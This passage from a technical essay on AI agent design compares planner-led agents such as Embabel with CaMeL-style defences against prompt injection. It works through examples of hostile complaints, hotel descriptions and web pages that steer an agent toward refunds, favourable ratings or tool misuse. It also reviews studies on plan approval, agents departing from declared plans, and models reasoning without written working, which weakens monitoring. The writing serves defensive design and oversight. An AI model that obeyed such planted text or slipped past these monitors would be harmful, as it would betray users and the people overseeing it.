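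Embabel plans with A*, which doesn't process prose, so hostile text can't manipulate the planner directly as it can an LLM. But Embabel plans again after every action, which weakens this protection. Suppose an LLM reads a customer's complaint and records whether the goods arrived damaged, which is a condition for a refund. A hostile complaint that gets the LLM to record "damaged" makes the refund available, and the next plan includes it. Under plan-then-execute, the steps would have been final before the LLM read the complaint.

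Hostile text can therefore steer an Embabel agent into any sequence of actions that the preconditions allow, but no others. A missing precondition, such as the fraud report, is then a bug that an attacker can exploit. A developer who wants the stricter guarantee could add code that compares each new plan with the first and stops the run if a sensitive action has appeared, but the agent would lose some of its ability to recover from failures.

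Neither design protects against malicious instructions in the user's own message. A user may paste in text from a hostile website without noticing that it contains instructions. These can influence the choice of agent or goal in closed or open mode, but not in focused mode.

Fixing an agent's steps in advance limits it more on some tasks than on others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, since the contents of an email should rarely determine which steps the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If its LLM can't see the query results, it can't tell when they fail to answer the question, so it won't know to try another query.

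### Values, verdicts and tools that stay exposed

Even with a fixed control flow, the contents of each step are open to attack. For example, a hotel could put instructions in its description for the LLM to choose that hotel. The researchers' booking assistant limits the damage by making its plan from the user's request alone and using a separate LLM without tools to rate each hotel. An Embabel action can have the same structure if the developer gives its LLM no tools.

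It also helps to rate each hotel in a separate call. If all the descriptions are in one prompt, a hostile one can lower competitors' ratings as well as raise its own hotel's. With separate calls and a rating from 1 to 10, it can at most raise its own hotel's rating to 10. Ordinary code can then discard hotels over the budget and sort the rest. The same design works for ranking products by their reviews or job applicants by their CVs, although a dishonest entry can still improve its own position.

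CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds protection for the values that pass between steps. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes how CaMeL works. A privileged LLM sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step needs to read untrusted text, a quarantined LLM extracts the values, which the interpreter stores without showing them to the privileged LLM. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

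For the shop, such a policy might say:

```
issue refund to an account:
    allow  if the account number came from the original payment
    deny   if the account number came from the customer's email
```

The plan is the same in both cases, so a check on control flow alone would miss the difference. Embabel's blackboard doesn't provide this protection by default, because an Account object has the same type wherever its number came from. A developer can imitate part of it by defining two types, PaymentAccount and ClaimedAccount, and having the refund accept only the first. This works for a few critical values but would become tedious for every field in a large application.

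*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares these checks with sandboxing, which restricts the systems an agent can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one that leaks confidential data, whereas CaMeL can block the leak based on where the data came from. The paper also criticises writing the plans in Python. Python determines types at runtime and lets errors redirect control flow, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will move through a plan.

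*CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to check plans in advance. One such rule is "Every refund comes after a favourable fraud report". It applies to the whole plan, so it could catch a missing precondition on a single action. But as with preconditions, someone has to think of the rule and write it.

Tracking where a value came from doesn't establish that it is true. If an LLM reads a hostile complaint and concludes that the goods arrived damaged, the record shows only that the verdict depends on the customer's text. A strict policy would deny every refund based on such a verdict, including legitimate ones. The shop could instead accept the verdict for small refunds and require a courier's report above 50 euros. An attacker might still get 50 euros, but the complaint can't change the limit, because it is set in code.

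Tool use inside an action needs its own protection, because an LLM that reads a hostile page while controlling a browser can misuse the browser without changing the plan. The developer can split the action in two. In the first, an LLM that has no tools for changing anything reads the page and returns a few typed values. In the second, ordinary code checks those values and submits a form. This loses some flexibility because the LLM can't react to what the form displays, but it keeps the page's text away from any LLM that can act on it.

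## What an explainable plan gives the people who oversee an agent

When no rule in code settles a matter, a company relies on people to approve an agent's steps or audit them afterwards. A plan gives these people reasons they can check. How much this helps depends on which questions the reasons answer and how people use the answers.

### Asking why

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list six questions people ask about plans: why the system took a step, why it didn't take another one, why its choice is better, why it can't do something, why it needs a new plan, and why it doesn't. They warn that a true answer can still be useless, such as "Because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly every step in every plan.

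People who ask why a plan does something usually want a comparison. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) describes a study in which 15 people watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, meaning they took the form "Why A rather than B?" The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a particular action at all.

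A program can answer such a question by forbidding the action the person asked about, running the planner again and comparing the two plans. Fox and colleagues do this for two planetary rovers. The planner has Rover0 sample a rock, and the user asks why Rover1 didn't do it. With Rover0's sampling action removed, the planner finds a plan that takes 63 time units instead of 53. Rover1 does all the work in this plan, so the user may ask about that next. A further search finds no plan in which Rover0 achieves anything except the rock sample, because Rover0 can't reach the soil site and only Rover1 carries a suitable camera. These facts, which are in the problem description, explain the original plan much better than the ten-unit difference does, but it took several rounds to reach them.

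The same method works for the version of StarNewsFinder with two sources of horoscopes. During the service outage, the planner chose composeHoroscope, in which an LLM writes the horoscope. A user could get these answers from the planner's inputs and costs:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | The writeup needs a Horoscope, and there was none on the blackboard. |
| Why not the horoscope service? | The rest of the plan would have cost 1.5 with the service. It costs 1.2 with the LLM. |
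| Why now? | Both later steps need a Horoscope, so neither could run first. |
| What would have changed the choice? | A cost below 0.6 for the service, instead of the 0.9 it had during the outage. |

The answer about the service is a contrastive explanation. If the log holds only the chosen plan, the program has to run a second search to find the 1.5.

A second search can also reveal a planner's mistake. If an overestimate led the planner to choose the quickWriteup shortcut, the log would accurately record that search, and most readers would assume the plan was optimal. A second search to answer "Why not the full route?" would show that the full route was better.

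### Where the explanation stops

All of these answers take the goal, the facts and the costs as given. If an LLM supplied one of them, the planner's computation doesn't show how the LLM produced it. Suppose the shop's refund agent doesn't pay a customer, and the customer asks why. An employee can trace the decision to the fraud report. A refund requires a favourable report and this one was unfavourable, so the planner chose to pass the case to a person. But if an LLM wrote the report, the trace doesn't show why it was unfavourable. It also doesn't show why the LLM treated the message as a refund request rather than a complaint, or why the reply sounded cold.

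The employee can ask the LLM for its reasons, but the fluent answer it gives may have little to do with how it reached the verdict. That explanation is more text from the same process that produced the verdict. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it and is often useful evidence, but the LLM can also do part of the work without writing it down. A planner's trace records the comparison that selected a step, and anyone with the same inputs can repeat that comparison.

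According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be even harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

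When an LLM rewrites a planner's trace as friendlier prose, it can add a plausible reason that the trace doesn't contain. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) raises a similar problem, arguing that people in safety-critical work wouldn't accept an explanation from a different planner or model than the one they use and trust. The LLM's prose is safer if each statement links to the trace entry it describes.

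For the verdicts themselves, evidence is more useful than reasons. If the fraud action has to return the two earlier orders that looked suspicious, an employee can look them up and judge whether the LLM's verdict was right, even without knowing why the LLM gave it.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

A model-led agent can also write a plan before it starts, and its users may expect it to follow that plan. In September 2026, Oota and colleagues tested whether agents do so, using the open models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each task, the model chose a style of planning and wrote a plan, which went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. A rule-based program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted the plan's structure as intact if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, even with other actions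 in between. The researchers ran each test three times.

| Runs that kept the plan's structure | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench (software faults) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The 22–45% range in the paper's abstract for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of the plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

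These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly better (0.35), so people also find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. A longer plan gives the program more steps to miss, which may explain part of the decline. Leaving a plan isn't always a fault, since the agent may have learned something that made the plan obsolete, but a person who approved the plan would want to know that the agent had left it.

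Oota and colleagues then replaced the ReAct agent with executors, programs that enforce the structure of the chosen planning style. This guarantees the order of the steps but not their completion. In ALFWorld, the executor for fixed plans finished every step in only 58.7% of DeepSeek's tasks before it used up its budget. Oota and colleagues emphasise a rise in DeepSeek's success rate there from 48% to 92%, but the 92% comes from an executor that tries several plans and keeps the best result. The fixed-plan executor, which doesn't get these extra attempts, reached 56%.

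With Embabel's GOAP planner, as with these executors, ordinary code runs the plan's next action. A log entry that gives "book a flight" as the next action therefore reliably shows what will run next, unlike the same line in an LLM's plan. The later steps may change, because Embabel plans again before it reaches them.

### What people notice in a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's planning and execution helps them judge when to trust it. In a simulation, 248 participants used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and turned each step into an action. Four groups of 60 to 64 participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the actions. For each task, participants stated whether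 they trusted the plan and the execution. Trust counted as well placed if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| What participants could change | Plan quality (1–5) | Well-placed trust in the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 51% | 54% |
| Actions | 3.8 | 50% | 53% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 50% | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 50% | 56% |

Involvement didn't improve people's trust, and the differences in correct results weren't statistically significant. The assistant's original plans were flawed for three of the six tasks. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed one. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Only 10–13% of participants in the groups that could edit this plan got a correct result,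 and nobody in the other groups did.

Editing also made good plans worse. The plan for setting an alarm started with a perfect score of 5, but its average fell to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Correcting actions helped more consistently. For a trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct actions got this task right 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the others. Participants also reported more mental effort and less confidence when they were involved.

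A perfect plan still led to a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, and in nearly half of those 235 the assistant had filled in a wrong value. A planner-led agent has the same weakness, because a wrong value, such as a wrong date, doesn't change the plan.

The participants had no money of their own at stake. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, and current models would make far fewer of these mistakes. But better models don't necessarily make people better at spotting the errors that remain. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people with a programming agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

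A plan that looks good may also be little more likely to succeed than one that looks bad. When Oota and colleagues had an LLM rate the quality of plans in ALFWorld, the ratings barely correlated with success on individual tasks (0.18 at most).

### A better way to present the plan

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studied plans that coding agents write for developers. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed described skimming, rushing or passing through their review of plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

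The researchers then built Waypoint, which shows a plan with its assumptions, the evidence for each, the alternatives the agent rejected and the tests the finished work must pass. Developers can comment on or reject any of these. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out the accepted plans alone.

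| | Normal plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The developers used the extra time to ask for more substantial changes, and the agents usually made them. The requests differed between the two conditions, though, so the figures in the last row aren't directly comparable. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the normal mode were about testing, final checks or delivery in small steps.

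Developers were more willing to approve the plan with Waypoint, but a short quiz showed no significant difference in how well they understood the code and the plan. A clearer presentation may raise confidence more than understanding, but 16 people and three questions are too few to settle this. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents wrote without any plan. However, the tests missed some serious gaps. One implementation passed even though the agent wrote only the server code and left out the planned web and mobile parts.

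A GOAP plan gives a reviewer less to work with than Waypoint does, because it is little more than a list of action names. A developer could add the most useful information from the action definitions, such as which conditions depend on an LLM:

```
book a flight
    needs:      a flight that suits the conference
    decided by: an LLM, from the search results
    needs:      a price of at most 600 euros
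    decided by: code
```

A manager with two minutes could then look at the flight times and leave the price to the code.

### Approval when the plan keeps changing

Suppose a manager approves a plan to search for flights to Lisbon and book one. During the search, another booking uses up the department's travel money. Embabel plans again after the search, and the new plan cancels a trip to Oslo before booking the Lisbon flight. The approval in the log is for the original plan, which didn't include the cancellation.

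Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence of a plan change. Code that compares plans to guard against hostile text can also detect when the steps have changed:

```
approved:       search flights, book a flight
after search:   book a flight                  continue
                cancel Oslo, book a flight     ask again
                use the travel desk            ask again
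```

The approval should cover the values that matter as well as the step's name, because the step is still "book a flight" if the fare has risen from 400 to 590 euros or the LLM has changed the date.

Asking the manager after every change would catch the cancellation but also interrupt them about harmless changes, such as an extra hotel search. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the likely result as approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. A company can reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask again only when a new plan adds a step that spends money, contacts somebody or is hard to undo.

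To make the remaining questions more informative, Fox and colleagues advise checking whether the current plan still works rather than replanning continuously. In one of their examples, software for an underwater vehicle keeps a list of the facts the rest of the plan depends on. At time 215, the vehicle finds that it can't travel between two points, which the plan requires it to do at time 401. The software can report both the changed fact and the later step that will fail.

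An agent framework could keep the same kind of list for an approved plan. The manager would then see "The travel money has run out, and booking a flight needs it" instead of just a new list of steps. Embabel would still need to compare plans, because it can also switch to a lower-cost plan when nothing has failed.

A person can also approve the goal or a single action instead of the plan, and each kind of approval catches different mistakes.

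| What the person approves | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, before the run | a new booking when the employee wanted to change an old one | harmful steps and wrong values |
| The plan, before the run | the Oslo cancellation, if it is already in the plan | a wrong date, and steps that replanning adds |
| An action and its values, just before it runs | 11 May instead of 12 May | a problem that only the whole sequence shows |

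Approving a goal takes one decision per run, and code such as Embabel's GoalChoiceApprover can make some of those decisions without a person. If a manager had to approve every action, with six actions per trip and 40 trips a day, that would be 240 decisions a day, most of them about harmless searches. If the agent asks only before bookings and cancellations, the number falls to perhaps 50.

He and colleagues' results favour approving individual actions rather than whole plans, since participants who corrected actions could fix the incorrect itinerary. For an agent that books trips, this supports asking the employee before each payment or cancellation. Reviewing the whole plan is worth the time when steps can affect each other, as with the Oslo cancellation. Even then, the request to cancel should include the reason, or the manager may approve it without noticing that the cancellation pays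 for another trip.

### What an auditor can do with the log

An auditor usually has to find a few bad runs among thousands, so the log should contain everything needed to replay a run, along with the goal, each plan and the action that ran. The auditor can then search for every refund the agent paid without a favourable fraud report, and does not have to interpret any prose.

A model-led agent can log its tool calls too, so this search doesn't require a planner. With a planner, an auditor can also find out why the refund was available and what the agent would have done under a different rule. For example, if the shop is considering requiring a courier's report for refunds above 50 euros, the auditor can add that condition, recompute the plans from last year's recorded states, and count the refunds it would have blocked.

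The log also has to cover what the planner can't explain. It must record the prompt, model version and output for each LLM call, as well as who gave each approval and which plan and values they saw. Felder and colleagues add that a record should separate an agent's account of its own work from an independent check, such as the airline's confirmation of a booking.

The EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems. These include many systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, but an agent that only books employees' trips would normally fall outside the category. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and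 stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the studies of plan approval suggest is a real danger. A planner's log could help a company meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't require a planner, and a list of plans wouldn't explain why an LLM gave an applicant a low score. The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
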